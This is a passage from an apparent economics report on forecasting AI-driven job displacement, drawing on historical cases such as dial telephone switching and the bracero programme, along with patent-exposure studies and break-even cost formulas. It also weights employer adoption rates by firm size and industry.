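Data from nearly 3,000 US cities fit this account. By 1940 automatic switching had reached 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities, 79 per cent of those ranked 51 to 100, 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 per cent of the rest. Young women's employment rate, by contrast, had no detectable link with adoption. This is surprising because nearly all operators were women, most of them young, and AT&T's records contain complaints of scarce operators and rising wages. The likely explanation is that the company's growth created the scarcity. Before a city converted, a rising share of its young women worked as operators while their overall employment rate stayed flat. The result is evidence against the simple idea that firms automate wherever workers are hard to find. It can't rule out an effect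 of labour cost, though, because employment rates are only a rough proxy for a tight labour market and don't measure wages.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, but regulation is unlikely to be the main cause of its delay. Under rate-of-return regulation, public officials set telephone prices to limit what the company earned on its capital. A firm in that position may gain little from cutting its costs, but it does gain from buying equipment, because a larger stock of capital justifies higher prices. Newspapers of the time often reported price rises when a city switched to dial. The change to dial was also slow in Britain and Australia, where state-owned postal services ran the telephones. It took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia.

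City size was a strong predictor, but individual conversion dates were still hard to predict. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, mention Lawrence and Lowell, two similar Massachusetts mill towns ten miles apart. Lawrence converted in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939, because managers of AT&T's regional companies made their own decisions. A forecast of the order of adoption will probably get many pairs of similar cases wrong.

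The logistic curve predicts adoption across the whole network fairly well. Automatic switching served 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, those two points give a speed of about 0.12 and a midpoint in 1936 or 1937. The curve then reaches 95 per cent in the early 1960s and 99 per cent around 1976, close to the actual finish. This is much more accurate than the prediction aired at Congressional hearings around 1940 that the service would be completely mechanised "in a few years". But the curve overestimates early adoption, giving 12 per cent in 1919, when AT&T had barely begun.

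### What happened to the operators

When a city of up to 100,000 people converted to dial telephones, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. This drop is hard to see in the national totals. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, even though almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by then. That number fell to 153,000 by 1940, but the number of operators running private switchboards at hotels, hospitals and other firms grew from 23,000 to 41,000 over the same decade. Overall, the occupation shrank by only 5 per cent in the 1930s, while the share of telephones with dials nearly doubled. The displacement is visible only in a comparison of converted cities with unconverted ones, so a forecaster who relied on national headcount would have concluded that dial telephones were harmless to operators' jobs.

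Most women changed their surname on marriage, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them across censuses. Operators whose city converted were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone-company operators at the next census, which reduced the usual rate of staying by roughly a third. Few found other work in the telephone industry or at private switchboards. Operators over 25 at the start did worst, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The women who did have jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

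Women who came of age after a city converted fared better. Operating had provided about 2 per cent of jobs for young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired from. Staff turnover was up to 40 per cent a year, so it had been a first job for many more. Their employment rate did not fall after a city converted. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed such staff before, and others took lower-paid work such as serving food. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had cut demand. An occupation can therefore lose most of its local jobs without raising joblessness among the people who would have entered it, so employment rates by age or sex are a poor check on forecasts about occupations.

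### Two centuries of patents

Telephone operators are only one occupation, which economists chose because its history is so clear. Patents let researchers compare many more. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2019), in *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, matched breakthrough patents since 1850 to workers' tasks, much as Michael Webb did with newer patents. Glass blowers, for example, score high on this measure in the early 1900s because their tasks resemble the work described in a patent for making glass sheets by machine. Employers cut the blowers' wages by 40 per cent, and within a generation the hand trade had almost disappeared.

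Occupations whose tasks resembled new breakthroughs generally went on to lose jobs and pay relative to others. Before 1980 these were mostly manual occupations. Since then inventors have turned more towards cognitive tasks, which involve handling information. Work that depends on dealing with other people has had low exposure to new breakthroughs throughout.

However, an occupation that resembles a patent doesn't always lose work to the invention. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) separates technologies related to routine tasks, which it treats as labour-saving, from those related to non-routine tasks, which it treats as helping workers produce more. Existing workers' earnings fell after both kinds, but employment fell only after the labour-saving kind. It rose after the other, as new hires took up the new methods. Falling pay among existing workers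 is therefore not enough to show that an occupation is shrinking.

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, had a language model write a task list for every census occupation in each decade. They then measured the average exposure across each occupation's tasks and how concentrated it was in a few of them, which the average alone does not show. For example, two occupations with ten tasks each could both have an average exposure of 30 per cent. In the first, new machines can do 30 per cent of every task. In the second, they can do three tasks completely and seven not at all, but workers can move their time to those seven.

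Occupations one standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) higher in average exposure grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over the following decade. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those with exposure one standard deviation more concentrated grew 6 to 7 points more. The second result is less certain because it shrinks sharply once Liu and colleagues account for how much manual and cognitive work each occupation involved.

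These effects matter, but they are too small to rank occupations by themselves. The standard deviation of growth over a decade across occupations was about 75 points, so a difference of 12 points is only about a sixth of a standard deviation. The relationship also disappears between 1880 and 1920, during a great wave of mechanisation. Liu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including immigration, railways that opened new markets, and changing census definitions of occupations.

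Over the twentieth century, technology favoured occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. Liu and colleagues predict that AI will partly reverse all three trends. They note that occupations whose manual tasks were more exposed to new technology tended to lose jobs throughout the century. Those whose cognitive tasks were more exposed tended to gain jobs until about the 1960s and lose them afterwards, once computers could do some of those tasks instead of merely helping with them. Liu and colleagues assume that AI will mainly substitute for cognitive tasks that take less than five years of vocational preparation. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), they predict that demand for middle-skill occupations will grow 0.29 to 0.85 percentage points a year faster than demand for various kinds of white-collar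 work, with the largest gap over technicians and clerical workers.

The direction of this forecast comes mostly from the assumption that AI will replace office tasks. Under that assumption, occupations full of office tasks will lose ground, and two centuries of patents mainly help estimate how much. Kogan and colleagues (2023) also expect AI to displace office and administrative workers, though they call their estimates highly speculative. Three of these four authors also wrote the later paper, so the agreement between the two papers adds little evidence.

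### Generative AI on the same clock

Diffusion curves for different technologies are comparable only if they start at the same stage. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, start each curve at what they consider the first usable product. For electricity that is the transmission line from Niagara Falls, for computers the first mass-market PCs, for the internet its commercial opening, and for generative AI the release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

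| Technology | Year 0 | What the share measures | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1896 | Factory power | 10% at year 8 |
| Personal computers | 1977 | Employed adults using a computer at work | 25% at year 7, 46% at year 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | Employed people using it at work | 26% at year 5, 42% at year 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | Employed adults using it for their job | 33% at year 5, 45% at year 7 |

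By this measure, generative AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than the PC. The result depends on the starting date, and GPT-2 is a debatable choice because it was far from a tool an ordinary office worker could use. If we count instead from the product that set the mass standard, the PC had reached 25 per cent of workers three years after IBM's 1981 model, and generative AI had reached 45 per cent about three and a half years after ChatGPT.

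Neither way of timing adoption shows where it will level off. A slow logistic curve that rises to 100 per cent and a fast one that levels off at 50 per cent fit the shares of 33 per cent in mid-2024 and 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 equally well. The slow curve implies 58 per cent by mid-2028 and the fast one 49 per cent, so a forecaster will have to wait for new data or find other evidence about who can benefit from the tools.

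Workers are also well ahead of their employers in using AI. Only 24 per cent of US employer businesses were using it in October 2026, even when the survey question counted use in any business function. Esposito and Zhang observe that firms lagged behind workers in adopting the PC too.

They also found that job losses came sooner than most of the job gains. They divided US firms into those that had employees before 1977 and those that first hired later, and followed both groups in 84 industries to 1998. By 1982, industries one standard deviation more exposed to automation patents had lost more jobs at the older firms, equal to 5 per cent of the industry's 1978 employment, and had gained less than 1 per cent at the newer firms. By 1998, the loss at older firms was about 9 per cent and the gain at newer firms about 6 per cent.

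Only the early loss is well established. Its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, is 1.8 points. The standard errors for 1998 are 6.6 and 7.2 points, so neither 1998 estimate is distinguishable from zero. The exposure measure also relies on hindsight, because Esposito and Zhang used patents from the entire 1980s, many of which did not exist in 1982. The result makes it plausible that established employers shrink before new ones grow, but it doesn't show that anyone could have identified the vulnerable industries in 1978.

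If the sequence holds for AI, early counts at existing employers will overstate the eventual loss. So far, those counts show little evidence of a loss from AI. From late 2022 to early 2026, losses at continuing US establishments were 1.1 points larger in industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models, with a standard error of 1.9. Esposito and Zhang point out that slow diffusion and no effect would look the same in such data.

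### Where the comparison breaks down

AT&T had to buy, house and maintain its switches. Users of generative AI mostly rent it, by the month or by usage, and reach it through a computer they already own, while the developer has paid for the data centre. This removes much of the fixed cost that kept automatic switching out of small towns, so a sole trader can start using a new model on the same day as a multinational. Office workers can also open a chatbot without asking anyone, whereas an AT&T operator couldn't have bought her own switch.

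But AI is easy to adopt only where it can work without changes to the process around it. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish uses of AI that fit into an existing process, such as spotting fraudulent payments, from uses that need a new system around them, and Feigenbaum and Gross adopt this distinction. The table applies the four features to two past technologies and to two uses of the same kind of chatbot.

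| | Hybrid seed | Telephone switching | A small business drafts its own adverts with a chatbot | A retailer puts a chatbot on its support desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks replaced | None | Connecting local calls | Writing a first draft | Answering common queries |
| Fixed cost | Low | Very high | Almost none | Integration and testing |
| Who decides | Each farmer | Regional managers | The client | The retailer's managers |
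| Other work that must change | Little | Nearly everything | Checking the draft | Order systems, refund rules, handovers to staff |

Like the Iowa farmers, most of whom first tried hybrids on a small part of their land, the small business can try the tool on one advert and use it more if the result is good. The copywriter who used to get the order loses it at once, because the business doesn't need to reorganise first. The retailer's position is closer to AT&T's, though on a far smaller scale, and its support agents have more time before they are displaced. A single historical adoption rate for "AI" would be wrong for both occupations, so a forecaster needs to choose a comparison for each.

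Neither history has a good counterpart to workers adopting the technology themselves. A translator who drafts with AI may finish sooner and keep the same fee. In that case, adoption is complete but nobody has lost work. Displacement begins when the employer or client notices the time saved and buys fewer hours. High use among workers is therefore weaker evidence of coming job losses than equally high use among employers or clients.

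The operators' case was also unusually simple. Feigenbaum and Gross note that mechanical switching only replaced labour, whereas AI covers many tools with different effects. They add that local operators lost their jobs more abruptly than people in most occupations now at risk are likely to.

All these histories are biased towards automation that succeeded. Hybrid seed and the dial telephone are famous because they were widely adopted. Kogan and colleagues select breakthrough patents partly by their resemblance to later patents, so an invention that no later patent resembles can't qualify. Suppose that 20 inventions could each do half of some occupation's tasks, but only five spread and cut jobs. A historian who studies those five will find that job losses followed high exposure every time, although this happened with only a quarter of the 20 inventions.

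Forecasters can reduce this bias by choosing comparisons on the four features before looking at the outcomes, and by counting trials that failed. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s should be counted, because at the time they were evidence that operators' jobs were safe. It also helps to compare places that adopted a technology with places that didn't. About nine in ten of the cities in the telephone study had not converted by 1940, so its findings about city size rest on non-adopters as much as on adopters. That protects the ranking of cities from this bias, but it doesn't show how many promising machines no telephone company ever bought.

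## Comparing the cost of the worker with the cost of the machine

The small business that drafts its own adverts and the retailer that automates its support desk can both do the same sum before they decide. Automating a task saves money if

wage cost of the task > AI fee + wage cost of human review + integration cost ÷ volume

Volume is the number of tasks the system will handle before the employer has to replace or rebuild it. Solving for volume gives the point at which the investment breaks even:

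break-even volume = integration cost ÷ (wage cost − review cost − AI fee)

Suppose a support agent costs $24 an hour and spends ten minutes on each customer query, so each query costs $4.00 in wages. A chatbot provider charges $0.50 a query, and an agent takes two minutes to check each answer, which costs $0.80. The company saves $4.00 − $0.80 − $0.50 = $2.70 a query. If integration costs $500,000, the company breaks even at about 185,000 queries.

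An agent who works 1,800 hours a year closes 10,800 tickets, so 185,000 tickets are about 17 years of work for one agent. A company with 170 agents on such tickets gets its money back in about five weeks. A company with three agents needs nearly six years, and by then it will probably have changed its chatbot or its order system.

The break-even volume is sensitive to pay and to the time spent on review.

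| Change | Wage cost | Review | Fee | Saving per ticket | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | $0.80 | $0.50 | $2.70 | 185,000 |
| Agents cost $12 an hour | $2.00 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $1.10 | 455,000 |
| Review takes five minutes | $4.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 | 333,000 |
| Review takes nine minutes | $4.00 | $3.60 | $0.50 | −$0.10 | Never |

Halving the wage more than doubles the threshold, because the fee stays at $0.50 while the other two amounts halve. The cost of review can also include the cost of failures. If the chatbot gets one ticket in five wrong and an agent has to start again, the average ticket costs another $0.80.

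The rule holds only if the company uses the saved minutes to cut its wage bill or to do other useful work. It also leaves out any non-financial reasons an employer may have to wait. The record of past automation can show whether employers automate more when labour costs more.

### When farm labour became scarce

Comparing well-paid occupations with badly paid ones is a poor test of whether labour costs affect automation, because the work differs in many ways besides pay. Economists therefore look for a shock, an event that changes the cost or supply of labour while the job stays the same.

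One such shock hit American farms in the 1960s. Since 1942, agreements with Mexico had let farmers hire Mexican labourers, known as braceros, for a season at a time. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. In 1962 the Kennedy administration sharply raised the wage that farmers had to pay braceros, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964, mainly to improve pay and employment for American farm workers.

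Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared 46 states by how heavily they had relied on braceros, measured by Mexican workers' share of hired seasonal farm labour in 1955. For a state with a share of 30 per cent, their model predicted that farm wages would rise 12 per cent if farmers changed nothing else, and 3 per cent if farmers could only add more of the equipment they already used. But wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers, and the data were precise enough to reject both predictions. Farms in those states didn't hire more American seasonal workers either.

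Evidence from tomato farming suggests that growers mechanized instead. A harvesting machine had been on sale since the late 1950s. It roughly doubled what each worker could harvest, but few growers used it in its first several years. California's tomato growers, who relied heavily on braceros, adopted it rapidly as soon as the programme ended. Ohio's growers, who had employed almost no braceros, did not make a similar switch.

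Farmers responded to the shortage of workers by automating only where a good machine was ready, and otherwise grew less. Clemens and colleagues looked at six crops that had no such machine, including lettuce, strawberries and asparagus, and found large and lasting falls in output for five of them, relative to states that had used fewer braceros. Output of tomatoes and cotton, which had machines, dipped only briefly.

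The evidence on wages covers nearly the whole country, but the evidence on machines is thinner. Annual figures for the tomato harvester exist for just two states, and Clemens and colleagues call the evidence for mechanisation suggestive. Growers may also have let the programme lapse because machines had already made braceros unnecessary, which would reverse cause and effect. That seems unlikely, since support in Congress fell only among representatives of states that didn't depend on braceros.

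A forecaster who waited for farm wages to rise would have missed the switch to machines. When only some growers use a machine, a loss of workers can lead others to adopt it without raising pay. Labour shortages are therefore worth tracking separately from wages. Shortages don't always matter, since AT&T's conversions had no detectable link with labour-market tightness, but a tomato grower had much less to reorganise than a telephone company.

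The Mississippi flood of 1927 produced a slower response. The river broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles of a region where white planters grew cotton with poorly paid black labour. Planters had used laws, patronage and the threat of violence to keep these workers from leaving. After the flood displaced them and exposed them to further abuse in refugee camps, many left.

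*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares flooded and unflooded land across 163 counties in four states. From 1920 to 1930, the black share of the population fell by 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones, equivalent to a drop from 50 to 43 per cent. Total population hardly changed, because white people moved in. Planters had lost their cheapest workers rather than workers in general, so the flood is a fairly direct test of labour cost.

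In 1930 the value of farm machinery was about the same in flooded and unflooded counties. By 1940 it was between 46 and 81 per cent higher in the flooded ones, depending on which other differences between counties the estimate accounts for. The gap widened over time, whereas it should have appeared at once and then closed if planters were only replacing equipment that the flood destroyed. Counties near other large southern rivers, which had no such flood, showed no similar rise.

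Interdependent tasks probably explain part of the delay. Tractors could cut the labour needed for planting and cultivating cotton by about 30 per cent, but planters still needed many workers at harvest and often kept them on annual contracts to ensure they would be available. A planter who bought a tractor in 1930 might therefore have saved little in wages. Mechanical cotton pickers became widely available only in the 1950s and 1960s.

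Hornbeck and Naidu had no county data on wages, so their result doesn't show how much machinery planters buy for each extra dollar of pay. It does give a sense of timing, since cotton planters took more than a decade to respond, while tomato growers with a suitable machine responded almost immediately.

### Buying a robot and inventing one

Differences in the minimum wage show more directly how pay affects automation. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, linked US manufacturing plants' imports of industrial robots to census records from 1992 to 2021. They compared similar firms on either side of state borders, where the legal minimum differed. A 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 per cent relative to its average.

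The 8 per cent is a relative increase in an adoption rate that may already be low. If 5 plants in 100 would otherwise have adopted robots, the increase brings the number to 5.4. A forecaster who read the result as 8 extra plants in every 100 would overstate the effect twentyfold.

Wages also influence which machines exist for employers to buy. Hemous, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, studied how companies that patent machinery respond to the wages their customers pay. These companies produced 2 to 5 per cent more automation inventions for each 1 per cent rise in the cost of low-skilled labour.

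An earlier version, *Induced Automation* (Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues, 2022), describes the method in detail. It covers 3,236 firms from 1997 to 2011 and uses labour costs in 41 countries. It estimates where each firm's customers were from where the firm had previously patented its machinery. For example, a hypothetical Italian firm has filed half of its foreign machinery patents in Germany and half in Japan. If low-skill labour costs rose by 4 per cent in Germany and stayed flat in Japan, the average for its foreign customers would rise by 2 per cent, and the firm would be expected to produce 4 to 10 per cent more automation inventions.

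Two further results make it more likely that wages caused the change. First, inventions in machinery that didn't automate anything showed no such change, so a general boom in engineering is an unlikely explanation. Second, after Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005, foreign firms that depended more on the German market produced fewer automation inventions than those that depended on it less. Economists credit the reforms with increasing the supply of labour and lowering its cost, especially for low-skilled work.

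Forecasters can't use the range of 2 to 5 to predict adoption, because it measures how many machines companies invent rather than how many employers buy them. Inventors consider wages in every country where they might sell a machine, while an employer considers only wages in its own country. Once the machine exists, employers can buy it even where wages never rose, so higher wages in Germany could eventually displace workers in Poland.

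In the bracero and flood cases, the machines already existed, and the same is now largely true of generative AI. Companies built large language models for general use, and the pay of translators or receptionists probably had little influence on that decision. Wages may matter more for the specialised products that other companies build on those models, since occupations with a large wage bill are attractive markets. For a forecast covering the next few years, the history of adoption is still more useful than the history of invention.

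### High wages and rising wages

These studies all concern changes or local differences in the price of similar labour, so they give much less support to the idea that the best-paid occupations will be displaced first.

Suppose illustrators earn $50 an hour and receptionists $20. A 10 per cent rise in receptionists' pay should lead employers to automate more reception work. But illustrators' higher pay doesn't mean that employers will automate illustration before reception. Illustrators may be paid more because their work is harder to do well, in which case machines are probably worse at it.

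The closest test of whether labour shortages lead firms to adopt AI comes from Germany. *Evidence on the adoption of artificial intelligence* (2026) measures shortages by the number of vacancies that firms couldn't fill as planned. Firms with greater shortages were more likely to use AI, and they used it in more areas of the business. Because adopting AI may also create vacancies that are hard to fill, the study uses instrumental variables to isolate variation in shortages from outside the firm's own decision. The finding persists, which gives some support to using shortages to predict adoption. It is weaker evidence of displacement, because a firm that uses AI to cover an empty post hasn't necessarily cut anyone's work.

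Evidence on wage levels is more mixed. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses configuration files on the software site GitHub to measure adoption of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Adoption was generally higher in better-paid occupations, but it fell as wages rose among occupations that require a master's degree or more. Whether existing AI tools could handle an occupation's tasks explained more of the variation in adoption than wages and education combined. High adoption by well-paid people is only weak evidence that they will lose their jobs first.

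### An index that combines cost and capability

Hourly wages are a misleading measure of labour cost if some workers produce much more than others. Suppose one translator costs $60 an hour and finishes 12 pages in that time, or $5 a page, while another costs $30 an hour and finishes three, or $10 a page. If an AI tool costs $42 an hour, including the time someone spends checking its work, and produces six good pages, it costs $7 a page. The tool is cheaper than the second translator but not the first, although the first earns twice as much an hour.

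Economists call this comparative advantage. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, use it to build an index of adoption for German occupations. In simplified form, AI is worth using for a task if

cost of using AI ÷ AI productivity < wage ÷ worker productivity

The two wage terms are relatively easy to observe. The cost of using AI is harder, because it includes staff time, training and anything else that makes a tool awkward to use. The index takes three steps:

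1. Estimate how productive workers are at each task relative to their pay, using a survey of German employees linked to records on the workers and their workplaces.
2. Convert existing exposure scores into estimates of how productive AI is at each task.
3. Infer the cost of using AI for each task from how much workers already use it. If AI looks productive at a task and the workers are expensive, but few of them use it, the hidden cost must be high.

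The index combines the results for tasks into a score for each occupation. It accounts for almost 60 per cent of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, compared with 14 per cent for exposure alone. The two measures differ substantially for about 30 per cent of workers.

The third step uses adoption data to calculate a cost that the index then uses to explain adoption, so the difference between 14 and 60 per cent overstates the gain in predictive power. In an invented example, two tasks have the same exposure and the same labour cost, but half of workers use AI for drafting letters and only a tenth use it for updating patient files. The method assigns a higher user cost to updating patient files. An index that includes this cost will match the low adoption quite well, even if the true reason is a privacy law, a missing software connection or habit. A forecaster in 2022 had no adoption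 data of this kind, so they couldn't have calculated the cost.

The good fit is only partly automatic, because many occupations share tasks and a single cost for drafting letters has to suit lawyers, clerks and estate agents. If it does, the index reflects something real about the task. A stricter test would estimate the costs from half the occupations and predict adoption in the other half, or estimate them in one year and predict changes over the next three. Without such a test, the 60 per cent figure shows only how well the theory can describe adoption after the fact, and the improvement in a real forecast could be much smaller.

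The 14 per cent figure for exposure also depends on the data. *From Exposure to Adoption* found that occupational exposure strongly predicted the use of generative AI in European workplaces, and that workers' skills and their say in how the workplace is run strengthened the link. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) found that exposure measures differed widely in how well they predicted adoption. Those based on AI benchmark scores did better than those based on patents or focused on language models. Any richer index will look better if it is compared with a weak exposure measure.

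The index treats adoption as a comparison of costs and wages, but a worker who opens a free chatbot has no reason to compare its cost with their own pay. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 German employees for *Low Barriers, High Stakes* and distinguished adoption led by employers from adoption that employees start themselves. They found that 64 per cent of employees used AI tools, but only 20 per cent used them frequently. Occasional use costs almost nothing, so the break-even rule should work better for the systems that employers buy.

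Lindenlaub and colleagues' main idea is still useful for forecasting without adoption data. A forecaster can estimate the labour cost of each unit of output, add up the visible costs of using AI, and leave the hidden costs to separate predictors such as regulation. The result will fit past adoption less closely than the index does, but it won't rely on the adoption it is meant to predict.

### Offshore labour and cheaper AI

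Many employers can replace an expensive worker with a cheaper one abroad instead of with a machine, so the cost of AI should be compared with the cost of the cheapest acceptable worker. Before 1965, California's tomato growers could similarly hire braceros, who were Mexican guest workers, instead of using the mechanical harvester.

The table shows the support desk's break-even volume at three labour costs and two AI fees, again assuming ten minutes of work, two minutes of review and $500,000 in integration costs.

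| Labour cost per hour | Fee of $0.50 a ticket | Fee of $0.05 a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| $24 | 185,000 | 159,000 |
| $12 | 455,000 | 323,000 |
| $6 | 1,667,000 | 667,000 |

At the higher fee, the company with the cheapest agents needs nine times the volume of the company with the most expensive agents to break even. Cutting the fee tenfold lowers the threshold by 60 per cent for the first company but only 14 per cent for the second. Cheaper AI therefore lowers the threshold much more for offshore work than for well-paid work, where the fee was already a small part of the cost. Even if the AI were free, the threshold at $6 an hour would be four times the threshold at $24, because each hour saved would recover only a quarter as much of the integration cost.

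These thresholds assume that reviewers earn the same as agents. If agents cost $6 an hour but a US employee paid $24 an hour checks the answers, reviewing a ticket costs $0.80, compared with $1.00 for an agent to handle it. At a fee of $0.50, automation loses money on every ticket. At $0.05, it saves $0.15 per ticket, and the company needs more than three million tickets to break even.

The labour cost also depends on who decides whether to automate. An outsourcing firm that pays its agents $6 an hour may charge its American client $12. The client has more reason to automate because it compares the cost of AI with $12, while the firm compares it with $6. Offshore agents could therefore lose work because a client cancels the contract, even if the outsourcing firm never finds AI worth buying. A large outsourcing firm has plenty of volume, but it may have to pay for integration separately for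 each client if their order systems differ.

International data fit the idea that cheap labour slows adoption, but they are a weak test of it. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found that a country's income and share of white-collar jobs predicted its exposure to AI. Exposure accounted for 61 to 81 per cent of the variation in national AI use, depending on whether the data came from Microsoft, Anthropic or OpenAI. Poor countries have lower wages, but they also have fewer office jobs for a chatbot to help with, and these figures can't separate the effect of low wages from the effect of having fewer such jobs.

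There is some direct evidence that the fee matters little to businesses that already use AI. Anthropic (2025) found that use by companies that connect Claude to their own software was "surprisingly price-insensitive" across tasks. The break-even rule would predict this for expensive labour. If the fee in the first example doubled to $1.00 a ticket, the saving would fall only from $2.70 to $2.20. But the data leave out companies that looked at the price and decided against AI, which are the most likely to respond if it falls. Anthropic adds that where adjustment has a fixed cost, a business may be deciding when to adopt AI rather than whether to.

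Labour cost best predicts when AI will displace a worker if integration is expensive. If a chatbot can write both a $50 article and a $500 article well enough, and checking either one takes $20 worth of the client's time, the client saves money from the first article in both cases. With no integration cost to recover, the tenfold difference in the writer's fee doesn't change the break-even date. This may help explain why firms could replace freelance spending with AI so early, and it means that labour cost is a poor guide to which freelancers lose work first.

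## Finding which employers adopt first

Large firms should adopt first, because integration has a fixed cost and the employer with the most work to automate recovers it soonest. Technology-intensive firms should also adopt early, because integration costs less for a firm that already keeps digital records, runs software that a new tool can connect to and employs people who can install it. These savings can be large. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) notes that integrating industrial robots can cost up to four times as much as the equipment.

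Their main evidence is the US Annual Business Survey, which asked more than 300,000 employers about their technology use from 2016 to 2018, before generative AI. Only 3.2 per cent of firms used AI and 2 per cent used robots, but many of these adopters were very large. The last two columns of the table rank firms by number of employees within each narrowly defined industry.

| Technology | Firms using it | Workers in those firms | Use among the largest 1% of firms | Use among firms in the 50th to 75th percentile |
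|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.2% | 12.6% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| Robots | 2.0% | 15.7% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Dedicated equipment | 19.6% | 36.4% | 31.4% | 18.6% |
| Specialised software | 40.2% | 64.4% | 67.4% | 39.6% |
| Cloud computing | 34.0% | 61.8% | 63.5% | 33.4% |

The largest firms were three times as likely as mid-sized firms to use robots, but less than twice as likely to use each of the other technologies. That fits the fixed-cost explanation, since a robot is probably harder to install than a program. AI use therefore already depended on firm size about as much as ordinary software use did, and less than robot use did. Acemoglu and colleagues published these figures in November 2022, so a forecaster in early 2023 could have used them.

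The survey also supports technology intensity as a predictor. About 8 per cent of firms with cloud computing used AI, and the published shares imply a rate below 1 per cent among firms without cloud computing. But some firms may have bought cloud computing to run AI, and the survey can't show which came first. Among firms of similar size, younger ones were more likely to adopt AI, perhaps because they had fewer established routines to change.

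Of the firms that didn't use AI, 49 per cent said it was not applicable to their business and only 7 per cent said it was too expensive. These answers probably understate the role of cost, because a café owner may say "not applicable" when she means that AI wouldn't be worth the trouble. They are still a good reason to compare large and small employers within the same industry.

Pulito and colleagues used Danish surveys from 2023 and 2024 that grouped robots with other equipment, such as automated storage and self-service kiosks. Larger firms and firms that kept more of their information in digital form were more likely to use this equipment, after allowing for industry, region and workforce. Before these adjustments, the differences by firm size were modest, with between 31 and 41 per cent of firms in every size group using the equipment.

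### From employers to occupations

Occupations differ in where their members work, so a forecaster can turn adoption rates for employers into an estimate for each occupation:

expected adoption = sum over classes of employer of (share of the occupation's workers in that class × adoption rate in that class)

Suppose 60 per cent of an occupation's workers are in large firms, where the adoption rate is 40 per cent, and the rest are in small firms, where it is 15 per cent. The estimated adoption rate for the occupation is 0.60 × 40 + 0.40 × 15 = 24 + 6 = 30 per cent.

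US data allow a rough check of the method. TechInformed, a technology news site, cites Federal Reserve tables in which firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 per cent of firms but 56.2 per cent of employment. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of firms and 26.6 per cent of employment, which leaves 17.2 per cent of employment for those in between. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use in early May 2026 at 37 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees, 32 per cent for those with 100 to 249 and 19.8 per cent for all firms. If the 32 per cent holds for the whole middle group, the small firms must be at about 19 per cent to produce that overall figure. Weighting by employment then gives

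0.562 × 37 + 0.172 × 32 + 0.266 × 19 = 31 per cent

The Census Bureau's own employment-weighted figure, from a few months earlier, was 32 per cent.

Here are the same three rates applied to two invented occupations.

| | In firms with 250+ staff | In firms with 50–249 | In firms with under 50 | Expected adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents | 70% | 15% | 15% | 34% |
| Designers | 20% | 15% | 65% | 25% |

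Firm size alone can't separate occupations by much, because every occupation's score on these rates must fall between 19 and 37 per cent. Grouping firms by both size and industry gives a much wider spread. In the same survey, 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14 per cent in retail. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate was 50 to 60 per cent.

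The adoption rate in the formula should count workers, not firms. If a class contains one adopter with 9,000 employees and nine non-adopters with 1,000 each, 10 per cent of the firms have adopted but half of the workers are in an adopting firm. In the 2016–2018 survey, even among the largest 1 per cent of firms, only 5.5 per cent used AI, yet adopters employed 12.6 per cent of all workers, so a few giant firms must account for much of that figure.

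A firm may also adopt AI in a part of the business where the occupation doesn't work. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a special set of AI questions in the Census survey and found that 52 per cent of adopters used AI in sales and marketing, 45 per cent in strategy and business development and 41 per cent in IT. If the occupation with a 30 per cent estimate is marketing staff, and their employers follow this pattern, only about 16 per cent of them (0.30 × 0.52) work for employers that use AI in sales and marketing.

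The calculation covers employees only. Freelancers need a separate estimate based on their clients, who can simply stop hiring them.

### Size and technology in the generative AI era

Surveys disagree widely about how many firms use AI. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 78 per cent of US firms were using it, based on a survey of senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026. The Census Bureau found 18 per cent in the same period. Only about 10 per cent of businesses responded to the Census survey, although that was still about 117,000 businesses. Its question also changed in November 2025, from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A forecaster should therefore take all the rates for the formula from one survey with one wording, because an error that affects every class equally won't change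 the order of occupations.

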